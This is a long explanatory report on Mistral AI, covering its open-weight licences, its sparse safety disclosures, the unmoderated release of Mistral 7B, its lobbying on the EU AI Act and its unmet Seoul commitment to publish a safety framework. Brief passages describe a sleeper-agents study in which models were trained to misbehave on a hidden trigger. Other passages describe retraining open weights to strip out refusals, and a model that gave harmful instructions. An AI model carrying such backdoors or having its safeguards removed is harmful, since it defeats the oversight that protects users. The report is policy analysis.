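# What Mistral AI discloses about safety, and what European rules require of it

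## Mistral AI, its models and the documents that report on safety

Mistral AI is a French company that develops large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Arthur Mensch, a former Google DeepMind researcher, founded it in Paris in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who both came from Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). The company says it now has more than 800 staff. Most of the leading American developers keep their models on their own servers and sell access to them, but Mistral publishes many of its models as open weights. This means anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, which are the numbers a model has learned.

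Mistral AI sells mainly to companies and public bodies. They can use a model as it is, adapt it to their own data with a product called Forge, build applications in another called Studio, or give their staff the assistant Vibe. They can run the models on their own machines or pay Mistral AI to run them. The company's website names AXA, ASML, BMW, HSBC, BNP Paribas and TotalEnergies as customers, and Mistral AI says NATO and more than 20 national government entities are also customers.

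European governments have reason to care about Mistral beyond its products. In early 2025 Fortune's *Mistral’s secret powerbroker keeps Europe’s AI hopes alive* described the company as the only European start-up left that could plausibly compete with OpenAI and Google, after well-financed rivals in Germany and Britain had faltered or stopped making major models. Jean-Charles Samuelian-Werve, a board member who helped found the company, was pitching it to customers as a pillar of European sovereignty. Mistral also had political connections from the start through Cedric O, a former minister under Emmanuel Macron who was an early adviser and shareholder.

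Dependence on American suppliers became a concrete worry in June 2026, when a US export-control directive forced the developer Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for nearly three weeks. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Nolan that nobody can cut off access in this way once a model's weights are public. These arguments come largely from the company and its backers, but the public contracts suggest that governments find them at least partly persuasive.

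### The models and their licences

The table gives each model's size as its number of parameters. Large 3 and Large 4 are "mixtures of experts", which use only a fraction of their parameters to process each fragment of text. The table lists that fraction as "active".

| Model | Date | Parameters | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 7.3 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 123 billion | Mistral Research License |
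| Pixtral 12B | September 2024 | 12 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| Pixtral Large | November 2024 | 124 billion | Mistral Research License |
| Mistral Medium 3 | May 2025 | not disclosed | weights not released |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 675 billion (41 billion active) | Apache 2.0 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | 128 billion | modified MIT licence |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | about 1 trillion (49 billion active) | modified MIT licence |

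Apache 2.0 is the most permissive of these licences. It lets anyone use, change and pass on the model, for profit or not, provided they keep the licence text and notices with it. Mistral used it for its first model and, two years later, for one almost a hundred times the size, according to Mistral AI's model card *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*.

The research licence is much narrower, permitting only personal, scientific or academic use with no link to commercial activity. It does not cover an employee trying out the model in daily work, or a proof of concept that a company hopes will earn money. The restriction also applies to the text the model produces. Willison, in *Mistral Large 2*, noted that the licence made the model less open than Meta's Llama 3.1, released the day before, and that commercial users could still use the model through Mistral's paid service.

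Mistral AI gave a commercial reason for such terms. When it introduced a similar "non-production" licence with its coding model Codestral, it said that other firms were building high-margin products on its technology and that this did not always contribute to its own success.

The modified licences of 2026 are a compromise. According to its model card, Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B*, Medium 3.5 was released under the MIT licence, a short permissive text comparable to Apache 2.0, but with an exception for companies with large revenue. The licence for Large 4 distinguishes between kinds of business instead. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral Large 4*, explains that a firm may run the model internally, or build it into fixed functions of a product it sells, without asking permission. A firm that sells hosted access to models needs a separate agreement with Mistral for any commercial use,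 whatever its revenue. It is less clear how the licence treats products in which customers can prompt the model freely.

For safety, the wording of the licence matters less than the fact that the weights can be downloaded. The research licence contains no list of forbidden harmful uses, and a downloaded file cannot be recalled under any licence. Someone who has the weights can retrain the model, for example to remove its learned refusals, and can ignore later corrections. Mistral plans to tighten Large 4's protections in the months after release, but Cornelißen notes that people who run their own copy will benefit only if they install the new version. Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.5* (2026) marks that model as deprecated from 31 October 2026, six months after its release, but copies on other people's machines will keep working.

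Open weights also let outside testers examine a model without the developer's permission, though the model's size limits who can do so. The standard version of Large 4 needs eight Nvidia B300 processors, which most university groups would have to rent.

### How Mistral released its first model

Mistral AI released Mistral 7B in late September 2023 by posting a magnet link on Twitter, which file-sharing programs use to fetch a file from other people's computers. 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions* pointed out that a file shared this way is practically impossible to delete as long as one person keeps sharing it. The written announcement, Mistral AI's *Mistral 7B* (2023), is dated 27 September and is almost entirely about performance. It reports that the model beat Meta's larger Llama 2 13B on every benchmark Mistral ran, and that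 anyone could use it "without restrictions".

The announcement now includes a short passage describing the Instruct version, which Mistral had trained further for chat, as a quick demonstration that "does not have any moderation mechanism". Mistral adds that it looks forward to working with the community on guardrails, meaning the prompts, filters and rules that block unwanted inputs or outputs. Using an archived copy of the page, 404 Media found that Mistral had inserted the passage at some point after Paul Röttger, an AI safety researcher, posted examples of the model's answers. A similar notice on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, also dates from after the release. Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-v0.1* says there that the model lacks moderation because it is a "pretrained base model", one without the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

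Röttger had compiled 178 questions and answers. In these and in 404 Media's own trials, the model explained how to kill one's wife and set out the supposed benefits of ethnic cleansing. It refused some requests, such as one about how to beat one's wife, where it suggested a therapist, but it gave seven steps for attacking a woman in the street. This pattern of refusals looks more like an accident of the training data than a policy.

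He objected mainly to Mistral's silence about safety. He told 404 Media that Mistral had either run no safety tests or kept the results to itself. He thought a well-funded company had a responsibility to be open about safety or the lack of it, especially when it offered its model as an alternative to Llama 2, which had been designed with safety as a central aim. Mistral did not immediately respond to 404 Media's request for comment.

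A companion post published the same day, Mistral AI's *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023), argued that businesses with access to the weights can set the guardrails they want, and that public institutions can audit open models for flaws. This is a reason to release a model without filters, but hardly a reason to omit the one sentence that would have told users there were none. Mistral moved more slowly with Large 4 three years later. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reported that the company planned about three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities before releasing the weights.

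### The documents in which developers report on safety

What outsiders can learn about a model's safety depends on what its developer chooses to publish. The most common document is the model card, which describes a model's abilities, limits, tests and licence. Meta's card for Llama 2, for example, reported scores on automatic tests of truthfulness and toxicity. Where the weights are open, anyone with the hardware can rerun such tests to check the reported scores. Cards vary widely in what they cover. The card for Mistral Large 3 lists weaker performance on images and difficult deployment as limitations, but reports no safety tests.

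A system card is longer and usually covers the product as well as the model. It describes which risks the developer looked for before release, who did the testing and what changed as a result. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, from March 2023, described how outside experts had tried to get dangerous help from the model, including with chemical synthesis, and printed some of its answers from before and after safety training. Readers can judge from such a document whether the developer looked for the right risks, but it is harder to tell whether the developer reported everything it found.

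A safety framework sets out a developer's rules for testing future models for severe risks and for deciding when not to release one. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, tied stricter safeguards to defined levels of dangerous capability. Frameworks vary in how much they commit a company to. According to the *Mistral Transparency Report*, a review by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), a framework has real content if the developer makes clear which harmful outcomes it scores, roughly how it computes the scores, and what result would block, delay or change a release. Outsiders can then compare the company's conduct with its own rules.

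Safety research papers are different again, because they need not be about a product. In a 2024 paper on "sleeper agents", researchers at Anthropic trained models to misbehave when they met a hidden trigger, and found that standard safety training often failed to remove the behaviour. Other researchers can repeat or dispute such an experiment and use its methods, but it doesn't show that any model on sale is safe.

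The Stanford reviewers checked Mistral's public material on Medium 3 against a long list of such items. They found no published evaluation of the model's risks, no named outside tester and no risk thresholds. They gave Mistral credit for the safeguards it offers its customers, including an optional safety prompt. Mistral also scored points under bug bounties, vulnerability reports and legal protection for researchers because its terms of service forbid vulnerability testing altogether, and the reviewers credit any clearly stated policy, even a prohibition. The scores measure disclosure, so a zero for risk evaluation does not prove that Mistral ran no tests.

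Mistral has since published a little more. Its announcement of the release of Large 4's weights, *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight*, includes refusal rates for malicious requests about hacking. A refusal rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model declines.

### Mistral's safety team and its research

Mistral has a safety team, though most of the evidence for it comes from job advertisements that survive as copies on recruitment sites. In November 2024 the company was looking for someone to evaluate and build safety mechanisms for its language models, according to Mistral AI's *AI Scientist* (2024). By March 2026 it wanted a person to lead an existing team. Mistral AI's *Lead AI Scientist Safety* makes that team responsible for safeguards in the models and in the systems around them. The work includes:

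- training methods that keep models safe in unfamiliar or adversarial situations
- classifiers that detect misuse by business customers
- defences against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model will read
- automated red-teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a model produce harmful output
- the investigation of safety incidents.

This list covers much of what a safety team at any developer does day to day, but it does not mention chemical or biological weapons, or any say for the team in whether Mistral releases a model. "Experience in AI safety" is listed as a desirable extra, not a main requirement, for the person who will run the team. Another advertisement from July 2026, Mistral AI's *Model Behavior Architect, Safety*, places the post on the safety team but describes general work on performance, reliability and usefulness, with nothing specific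 about harm.

Neither 2026 advertisement gives the size of the team. The Stanford reviewers looked for an organisation chart with headcounts and found no public information on how Mistral organises the people who build and deploy its models.

There is less evidence on research. Mistral has released tools, including a moderation service in November 2024 and Shieldstral, a small open-weights classifier for text and images, in August 2026. These help customers filter what goes into and comes out of a model, but they are not studies of what the model itself could do if misused. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open models are, lists no peer-reviewed paper and no datasheet in an entry that links to Mistral 7B Instruct, and describes the model card only as a pointer to a corporate blog post. Mistral has promised a detailed technical report for Large 4. It is unclear whether its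 safety staff have published research papers of their own.

### Three positions on disclosure

Mistral holds that rules should apply mainly to how a model is used. It also argues that open weights let deployers (the companies and people who use a model in a product or service) test the model and choose their own guardrails. Its critics respond that a developer that cannot reverse its releases should first publish how it tests for severe risks and what result would stop a release. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to provide documentation, and developers of the most capable models must also assess severe risks. One way for developers to show that they comply is to follow a voluntary code of practice, which Mistral has signed.

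## Mistral's case for regulating uses, and its lobbying on the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and modelled it on product-safety law, so the rules for an AI system depended on what people would use it for. This approach was hard to apply to the large models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, because those models have no single purpose. Members of the European Parliament wanted the law to cover the models themselves, which they called foundation models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, publicly opposed this, and his company lobbied against it in Paris and Brussels.

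### The argument for regulating uses

Mensch made the argument most concisely in a November 2023 statement, which Willison reproduced on his blog. He compared a foundation model to an engine and to the programming language C. People can write malware in C, he argued, but nobody regulates the language. Instead, society regulates its usage, with governments banning malware and engineers strengthening networks. He saw a language model as a more abstract way to program a computer, and thought nothing in its behaviour called for a different kind of law.

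Mensch argues that a model is a general tool, and that harm arises only when someone puts it to a particular use. The company that builds an application knows what that use is, so he would place the legal duties on the application. A hiring tool or a medical device would still be regulated, whichever model ran inside it.

The comparison with C leaves out the knowledge a language model contains. A compiler translates a program that somebody has already worked out into machine instructions, whereas a language model can do some of the working out. *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, makes this point by arguing that few other products can give people instructions for making malware, weapons or pathogens. It also points out that developers sell access to their models and so already treat them as products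 in their own right.

Cédric O, the former minister who advised Mistral, told a parliamentary inquiry in May 2026 that no law regulates hammers, but that people may not hit anyone with one, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026). Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, answered that a hammer does not decide where it will strike. She was thinking of online platforms, whose algorithms choose what people see, but her objection applies at least as strongly to AI agents, which choose their own steps towards a goal.

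O replied that the Act regulates power for its own sake. Extra duties apply once training a model has used a certain amount of computing, whether the model is then used to study clouds for the weather service, help a laboratory develop medicines or suggest cat videos. He is right that training compute doesn't indicate how a model will be used. But lawmakers chose it as a rough sign of what a model can do, and people can misuse a model's capabilities whatever its developer intended. A day earlier, Mensch himself had given the inquiry an example of such a capability, which is present before any customer chooses a use. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), he said Mistral's models could find all the software vulnerabilities publicly credited to Mythos, an Anthropic model.

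Many harms do depend on the setting. A model that invents dates is more dangerous in a hospital than in a recipe app. But this does not show that regulating uses is enough. Bruegel's *The European Union AI Act* (2024) explains that product-safety rules work for products with one purpose, because someone can assess the risks of that purpose, whereas a general model has no single purpose to assess. Some faults also enter during training. The Future of Life Institute argued that biased training data will produce discriminatory results whatever the application developer does, and that a flaw in a widely used model will recur in every product built on it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, similarly argued that a security weakness in one model can open a back door into many applications.

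Mensch answered this in a podcast interview that TubeGraph summarises. He argued that if regulators put pressure on application makers, those companies will demand better models, and model developers will feel a "second order pressure". This should work for faults that hurt a paying customer. A bank whose chatbot misleads its clients, for example, has reason to complain to its supplier or switch to another. It works much less well where the user is the source of the harm. Someone who downloads open weights to write malware has no regulator to satisfy and will not ask Mistral for a safer model.

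### What deployers know

Mensch defended the release of Mistral 7B by arguing that safety was the responsibility of those building applications. The model would give detailed instructions for making a bomb, which Llama, ChatGPT and Bard refused to do, and Mensch said at a conference that this "was not a mistake". Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023) reports that he thought the best route to safety was to build a model that could answer anything and then instruct it on what it may and may not answer. He accepted that companies like his own had one responsibility, which was to give application developers the tools to put guardrails around a model.

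Mensch still reasoned this way in 2026, when a deputy asked him about ethical limits in defence. Mistral works with the French armed forces ministry and, unlike some competitors, claims no say over how the ministry ultimately uses its products. Mensch argued that the army has a democratic legitimacy that a company lacks, and that Mistral owes it advice, including an explanation of how reliable the tools are.

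Small technology companies, many of which would be the deployers in this scheme, did not want the responsibility. In *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation*, published in December 2023, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which claims to represent more than 45,000 enterprises, called for tiered rules that would bind the large model developers. According to Silicon Republic's *European SMEs raise issue with potential AI Act changes*, the alliance wanted outside assessors to check the largest models, so that compliance would happen "at the source". Its members feared that they would otherwise pay for checking models they had not built.

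A deployer knows its own customers and setting better than Mistral can, but it usually knows much less about what went into the training or how the model will behave when someone pushes it outside that setting. Verfassungsblog applied here the idea from the economics of law that a duty should fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. A developer can run a test once and spare thousands of customers from repeating it.

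The tests that open weights make possible are useful to a bank with a team of machine-learning engineers, but less useful to a firm of ten people. Mistral must also test the model itself before it can give the army the advice that Mensch says he owes it. Because developers and deployers know different things, it seems that each should have its own duties, with the developer passing information to the deployer.

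### Whether heavy duties favour American firms

Mensch also makes an economic argument, which he set out under oath in May 2026. Paperjam's *Luxembourg held up as an example by Arthur Mensch* translates his conclusion as "Regulation favours the big players". He argued that regulation adds a fixed cost that only solid companies can absorb. He also said that companies compete to influence how officials will apply new rules, and that American companies have far more lobbyists in Brussels than Mistral does.

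As evidence, he said Mistral employs a compliance team of five because European laws on personal data, copyright and AI overlap without quite agreeing, and each of the 27 member states has its own body to enforce them. He called this tiresome but manageable, and worried more that founders would look at the rules and leave for the United States. He put Mistral's staff at about 1,000 at the time, so the team was about one employee in 200. Because the team also deals with several other laws, we can learn little from its size about what the AI Act's duties on models cost.

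The opposing economic argument is that exempting models would help the largest technology companies. The Centre for Future Generations' *Europe’s imperative to shape a safe AI future* argued that rules on applications would fall mainly on everyday uses of AI and on smaller businesses, while leaving a handful of large technology companies to regulate themselves. DW reported the same worry from the SME Alliance, which expected compliance costs to slow the adoption of AI.

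Which side is right depends on which models the law covers. A duty that applies to every model would burden new developers. A duty that starts only at a very high level of training compute would mostly not affect them, because few can afford to train such a model. O countered at his hearing that powerful models will become easier to train, and that small companies will then cross the threshold. He would rather impose strong duties on risky applications, and on companies with so many users that others depend on them.

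When Chatelain asked which articles caused the trouble, O could not remember. He also said that developers above the compute threshold need an authorisation, when they actually have to notify the Commission. Chatelain remarked that the Act had not stopped Mistral from growing. O answered that Mistral was founded before the Act, and that the better question was whether anyone could have founded it afterwards. There is no good evidence either way. Chatelain said her inquiry had looked for studies of what the EU's data-protection law had cost companies, but that nobody could supply one.

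### The negotiations of 2023

The Parliament adopted its position in June 2023. According to *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, a Social Europe article by Bram Vranken of the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, the Parliament wanted developers of foundation models to show that they had done what they could to reduce risks to fundamental rights, to check their training data for bias and to limit their environmental impact. They would also have had to document foreseeable risks, countermeasures and test results. The Council, which represents national governments, wanted instead to cover general-purpose systems and leave the Commission to settle the detailed requirements later.

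Mistral was then a few months old and had 22 employees. It obtained a meeting with Roberto Viola, head of the Commission department responsible for the Act, just over two months after its founding. In the summer it opened a lobbying office in Brussels and put O, France's digital minister until May 2022, in charge of EU relations. He advised Mistral on public affairs until February 2024.

He also started an open letter with René Obermann, the chairman of Airbus, and Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, a venture investor. The letter, from 150 European companies, warned that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty. O and Mensch both sat on the French government's advisory committee on generative AI, alongside representatives of Google and Meta.

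A German start-up, Aleph Alpha, made the same case in Berlin. It had twelve meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), and insisted in its lobbying papers that the law should regulate applications, not models. In October, French, German and Italian officials met the industry, and Robert Habeck, Germany's economy minister, afterwards called for "innovation-friendly" rules, including for general-purpose AI.

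The dispute nearly stopped the Act from passing. At a technical meeting on 10 November, France, Germany and other large countries asked the negotiators to withdraw the planned rules on foundation models, and the Parliament's representatives walked out. IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* reported that France and Germany argued the rules would hurt home-grown companies such as Mistral. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of the Parliament, said that when he left the room, he would have put the Act's chance of passing at 10% at most.

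France, Germany and Italy then circulated a joint paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation", under which developers would follow codes of conduct and publish model cards. Governments would consider penalties only after repeated breaches and a study of what had gone wrong. A parliament official called this "a declaration of war", according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). The paper's reasoning was very close to Mensch's. The three governments argued that the danger comes from how people apply AI, not from the underlying technology, according to TechInformed, which cited Reuters.

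Spain, which held the Council's presidency, set out a compromise in the Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), dated 28 November. (In a trilogue, the Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle a final text.) Every developer would have to evaluate its model by standard methods, document it, respect copyright law and summarise its training data. Developers of models that posed a systemic risk would also have to assess severe risks and report serious incidents, among other duties. The draft presumed that a model had high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^26 operations, and it treated a model as widely used once 10,000 registered business customers had access. The customer threshold resembles the test O says he would prefer. Developers could show compliance through a code of practice.

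After 36 hours of talks in December the negotiators agreed on a text in which each side could find something of its own:

- The Parliament kept binding duties on models, which France, Germany and Italy had opposed. It lost most of the particular obligations it had proposed, such as the checks on fundamental rights.
- The three governments kept codes as a way for companies to comply, but with legal duties behind them.
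- The threshold for the heavier duties came down to 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the Spanish draft, and so would catch more models.
- Developers below the threshold mainly had to provide documentation, and open-source models received broad exemptions.

Mistral asked the EU not to regulate models. The AI Act did regulate them, but it demanded little of the models Mistral was then releasing. Mensch told Le Monde that the final version was "perfectly manageable for us", and Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, was also content with it. A post on Verfassungsblog argued that the Act was too weak and should have required every developer of a foundation model to carry out red-teaming and add safety layers, as the better companies already did.

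### How much influence Mistral had

In a March 2024 report, Corporate Europe Observatory credits the two start-ups with a decisive influence. The report relies on research by two other watchdogs, Observatoire des Multinationales in France and LobbyControl in Germany. A French senator, Catherine Morin-Desailly, had already made the accusation in parliament. PYMNTS quotes her as saying, "We know that Cédric O and Mistral influenced the French government's position". In *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, Bareis also attributes the three governments' stance to pressure from Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

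Mistral clearly had access, and the governments adopted its argument and used its name. The most striking testimony in the watchdog's report comes from Stanislas Polu, a founder of another French start-up, Dust, who attended a dinner with President Macron to which Mistral was also invited. Polu wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen Macron make an announcement based on it the next. That is good evidence that Macron listened to start-ups, but it does not show what, if anything, Mistral changed.

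Factors other than Mistral's lobbying may also explain what the governments did. The Commission had started from the idea that the Act should regulate applications in 2021, before Mistral existed. In April 2023, the month Mistral was founded, an internal memo from the German economy ministry recommended that the ministry make itself visible in AI because the press was covering AI so widely. Larger lobbies were also active. DIGITALEUROPE's *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023), issued jointly with other trade associations on 23 November, named foundation models as one of two sticking points. Four days later, BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023), from a group of associations that included international technology companies, complained that the proposals did not fit the Act's risk-based approach.

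From this record, I think Mistral gave France an argument and, perhaps more usefully, an example of a French company to protect. Counts of meetings cannot show whether France would have taken a different position without Mistral.

### The charge of serving Big Tech, and the Microsoft talks

Corporate Europe Observatory went further and accused the start-ups of serving the aims of the large American companies. By its count, 78% of high-level Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with business interests, and the heads of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft had come to Europe to see political leaders. Mistral and Aleph Alpha could appeal to European sovereignty, which the American companies would have found awkward, and any relief they won from the rules would apply to all companies.

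In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Microsoft invested €15 million and would train and distribute Mistral's models on its servers. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the deal was already being prepared during the negotiations on the AI Act. He wrote that many of the people involved had noticed Microsoft, Google and others lobbying less towards the end, because Mistral was doing the "dirty work" for them. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* then reported that Mistral had been negotiating with Microsoft while it lobbied to soften the Act. Green members of the Parliament asked two commissioners to examine whether Microsoft had used Mistral as a front.

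The overlap in time damages Mistral mainly because it had been asking governments for lighter rules so that Europe could have an independent developer. It ought to have told them that it was in talks with Microsoft. But the overlap does not prove coordination, and Mistral had its own reasons to want light duties on models. The outcome also fits rather poorly with the theory that Mistral was a front. By Corporate Europe Observatory's own account, only GPT-4 met the threshold for the heavier duties when the negotiators struck their deal. GPT-4 belonged to OpenAI, Microsoft's closest partner, while Mistral's models fell below it. The large American companies did benefit, though, from the lighter rules on their smaller models.

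Mensch described influence in Brussels very differently when he testified in 2026. He said that American companies win the contest over new rules because they have more lobbyists, and that Mistral loses. This does not answer the charge, since a small company with access to a president can have more influence on a single negotiation than a company with a large lobbying staff.

The accusations against O concern his conduct as a former minister. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the French authority that polices conflicts of interest had forbidden him to lobby his former colleagues in government or to own shares in technology companies. The group also cites reports that his Mistral shares had earned him €23 million, and it contrasts his lobbying with his statement as a minister in 2022 that "we need more regulation" of AI, even if that meant a different framework from the American one.

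O told the inquiry in 2026 that his positions had not changed at all. He praised the EU's laws on digital services and digital markets, which he had helped to negotiate, and called the original version of the AI Act very balanced. He opposed the later decision to regulate the technology itself. This is consistent with his 2022 remark, since someone can want more rules for uses and none for models. His chronology is less convincing, because he dated the provisions he objected to from September 2023, but the Parliament had already adopted its rules for foundation models that June.

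### From the call for a delay to Mistral's white paper

Mistral's public tone softened once the Act was law. Mensch said in March 2025 that the Act had been premature and too focused on technology, but that it was "in a workable state" and not Europe's biggest problem (Bertuzzi, 2025). He was more worried about fragmented markets and about European companies' lack of ambition in adopting AI.

Four months later Mistral joined Airbus, ASML and other large companies in an open letter that asked the Commission to pause two sets of duties under the AI Act for two years. Sifted reports that the duties on general-purpose models were due to start in August 2025, and those on high-risk systems a year later. The signatories argued that companies needed a reasonable time to comply and that the Commission needed time to simplify the rules, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay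 EU AI Act* (2025).

The second request is hard to reconcile with Mistral's argument, because the duties on high-risk systems regulate uses, which is what Mensch says rules should do. Mistral can answer that it asked for a delay and clearer instructions, and that a rule can't protect anyone if nobody knows how to follow it. O, who had left Mistral by then, told the inquiry that he regretted the postponement of the high-risk duties, particularly where they protect children, although his new company sells educational AI to parents and would have had to comply.

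The Commission did not pause the duties for general-purpose models, which began on schedule, and Mistral signed the code of practice written under them. The high-risk duties were later delayed, but it is difficult to give the letter much credit for that, because the Commission had said in June 2025, a month before the letter, that it was open to a pause if the tools for compliance were not ready.

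In early 2026 Mistral AI set out what it wanted from Europe in a white paper that it called a playbook. The paper was public by 13 April, when Trend Reader (2026) discussed it. Most of its 22 measures concern visas, capital, public contracts and data centres. The sixth deals with digital regulation and is the nearest thing to a statement of what Mistral sought from the Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments to EU digital laws that was then under negotiation. Mistral asked the EU to:

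- remove overlaps between the AI Act and six other laws, including those on data protection and cybersecurity
- excuse a company from a requirement if it already meets an equivalent one under another law
- apply new rules only once the standards and guidelines for following them exist
- clarify the documentation that the AI Act requires and "define systemic-risk thresholds" for general-purpose models
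- let developers of general-purpose models into regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out products under a regulator's supervision.

The request about thresholds is vague, because the Act already contains one and Mistral did not say whether it wanted a higher number or a different metric. Mistral had asked the EU in 2023 to drop the duties on models altogether, but it did not repeat that request here. The 22 measures include no way to test models for severe risks.

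Elsewhere in the paper, Mistral is willing to have the EU regulate developers. Under its proposals, every commercial provider of AI models in Europe would pay a levy on its revenue to support cultural work, and in return would be protected from legal claims over training on material accessible on the web. AI providers with revenue above €500 million would have to publish independently checked assessments of their environmental impact before they could win public contracts, and would include the results in the AI Act's technical documentation. Mistral had already carried out such an assessment.

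The white paper proposes that companies training models in the EU with more than a certain amount of compute be required to use certified European infrastructure, particularly for the public sector and critical uses. O had told the deputies that it makes no sense for the law to use a compute threshold to decide which models carry extra duties. Mistral would presumably say that its own rule protects sovereignty and has nothing to do with how dangerous a model is. Still, the company's position can no longer be described as a simple preference for regulating uses over models.

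Mistral's effect on the Omnibus is harder to trace than its effect on the French government in 2023. The Commission proposed the package in November 2025, before the white paper appeared. The negotiations broke down in spring 2026 over machinery and medical devices, which the German government and the Parliament's centre-right wanted to leave to each sector's own laws, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter's *Trilogue Breakdown*. IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* reports that Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, and the engineering company Siemens pushed hardest in public.

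Mensch met the EU's competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera, in February 2026. According to the official note of the meeting, they mainly discussed competition policy and the Digital Markets Act, and Mensch stressed access to electricity and good data (Comte and Crofts, 2026). The delay to the high-risk duties matches what Mistral and many other companies had requested, but nothing in the public record connects it to Mistral in particular.

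## The critics' case that Mistral should publish how it handles severe risks

Even if the law regulated only how AI is used, as Mistral wanted, outsiders could test a model before its release only if Mistral gave them access. Otherwise, only Mistral can check beforehand whether the model could help someone make a pathogen or break into a power company's network. Banks, ministries and academics can run their own tests later, but by then the model is public.

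Discovering a severe risk after release is much worse with open weights, because the release is the last safety decision that Mistral fully controls. If OpenAI learns a month after launch that one of its hosted models gives good advice on nerve agents, it can add a filter, close accounts or withdraw the model. Mistral can take these steps only for customers who use its own service, not for copies that people have downloaded. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, lists Mistral Large 3 as having fully released weights and no tamper-resistant safeguards.

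The critics want Mistral to publish how it makes that decision. They can ask for this without opposing open weights or showing that any Mistral model is dangerous. They can also point out that Mistral has already promised to.

### What Mistral promised at Seoul

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organisations had agreed to a set of voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Mistral was one of them, alongside OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. An unofficial copy of the text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of a database of AI policy documents. The signatories undertook to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in France. They agreed that their approach would include:

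- thresholds at which the risks from a model would be intolerable, with an explanation of how the company chose them and examples of situations that would cross them
- the measures the company would use to keep risks below those thresholds
- the steps it would take if a model reached a threshold, which in the extreme meant committing "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all"
- the people responsible inside the company, and the resources they would have
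- the part, if any, that governments, academics and the public would play in assessing the risks.

The companies also affirmed current best practices, such as red-teaming for severe and novel threats and rewarding outsiders who find and report vulnerabilities. Mistral's record on the second is poor. The Future of Life Institute found no public bug bounty at Mistral, and the Stanford reviewers found that its terms of service forbade vulnerability testing.

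The text lets companies withhold details of how they carry out the commitments if publishing them would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. Companies should still share those details with trusted parties, including their home governments. This exception covers details, so using it to withhold the whole framework would be hard to justify. Signatories may also change their approach as the science develops, provided they give their reasons in public.

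The French summit opened in Paris, Mistral's home city, on 10 February 2025. Three days earlier, MLex (2025) reported that four more companies had signed, bringing the total to 20. It also reported that the signatories were expected to share their work before the summit began.

Most of them published something, though not all by the deadline. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, tracks what they published in a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In December 2025 the list showed frameworks from 12 of the 20 companies. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. The other six had published no framework: Mistral, 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI, which now calls itself Z.ai.

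Six months later nothing had changed at Mistral. The Future of Life Institute, which collected evidence until 3 June 2026, recorded "No Public Safety Framework" for the company. That was almost 16 months after the deadline. The institute's check came before the release of Large 4, so it does not rule out a later document. (The EU's code of practice also requires a framework for models with systemic risk, but that is a separate duty.)

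### Whether a developer behind the frontier owed a framework

Mistral could argue that a company without a frontier model has no thresholds to set under the commitments. They define "frontier AI" as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", and every mention of a model in the text refers only to these. When Mistral signed, its models fell below the AI Act's threshold for the heavier duties, which GPT-4 had already met.

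This reading works fairly well for the duties to test particular models, but less well for the promise to publish, which the companies made in their own names and with a deadline. Mistral knew the definition when it signed. It could have declined, or published a page explaining that its models did not yet qualify. Cohere, Naver and G42 were not leading the field either, but they published frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* links to an example draft that developers in this position can start from, called "AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI".

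Mensch has also made the defence harder to use by claiming that Mistral's models could match Mythos's publicly credited finds. Matching them would not make the models equal, because a flaw is easier to find once someone has described it. But the Future of Life Institute treats Mythos as a turning point because it found thousands of unknown flaws, and wrote working exploits for them, without human guidance. If Mensch was right, Mistral was close to the frontier in an area that safety frameworks usually cover. Published test results would show how much he was exaggerating, if at all.

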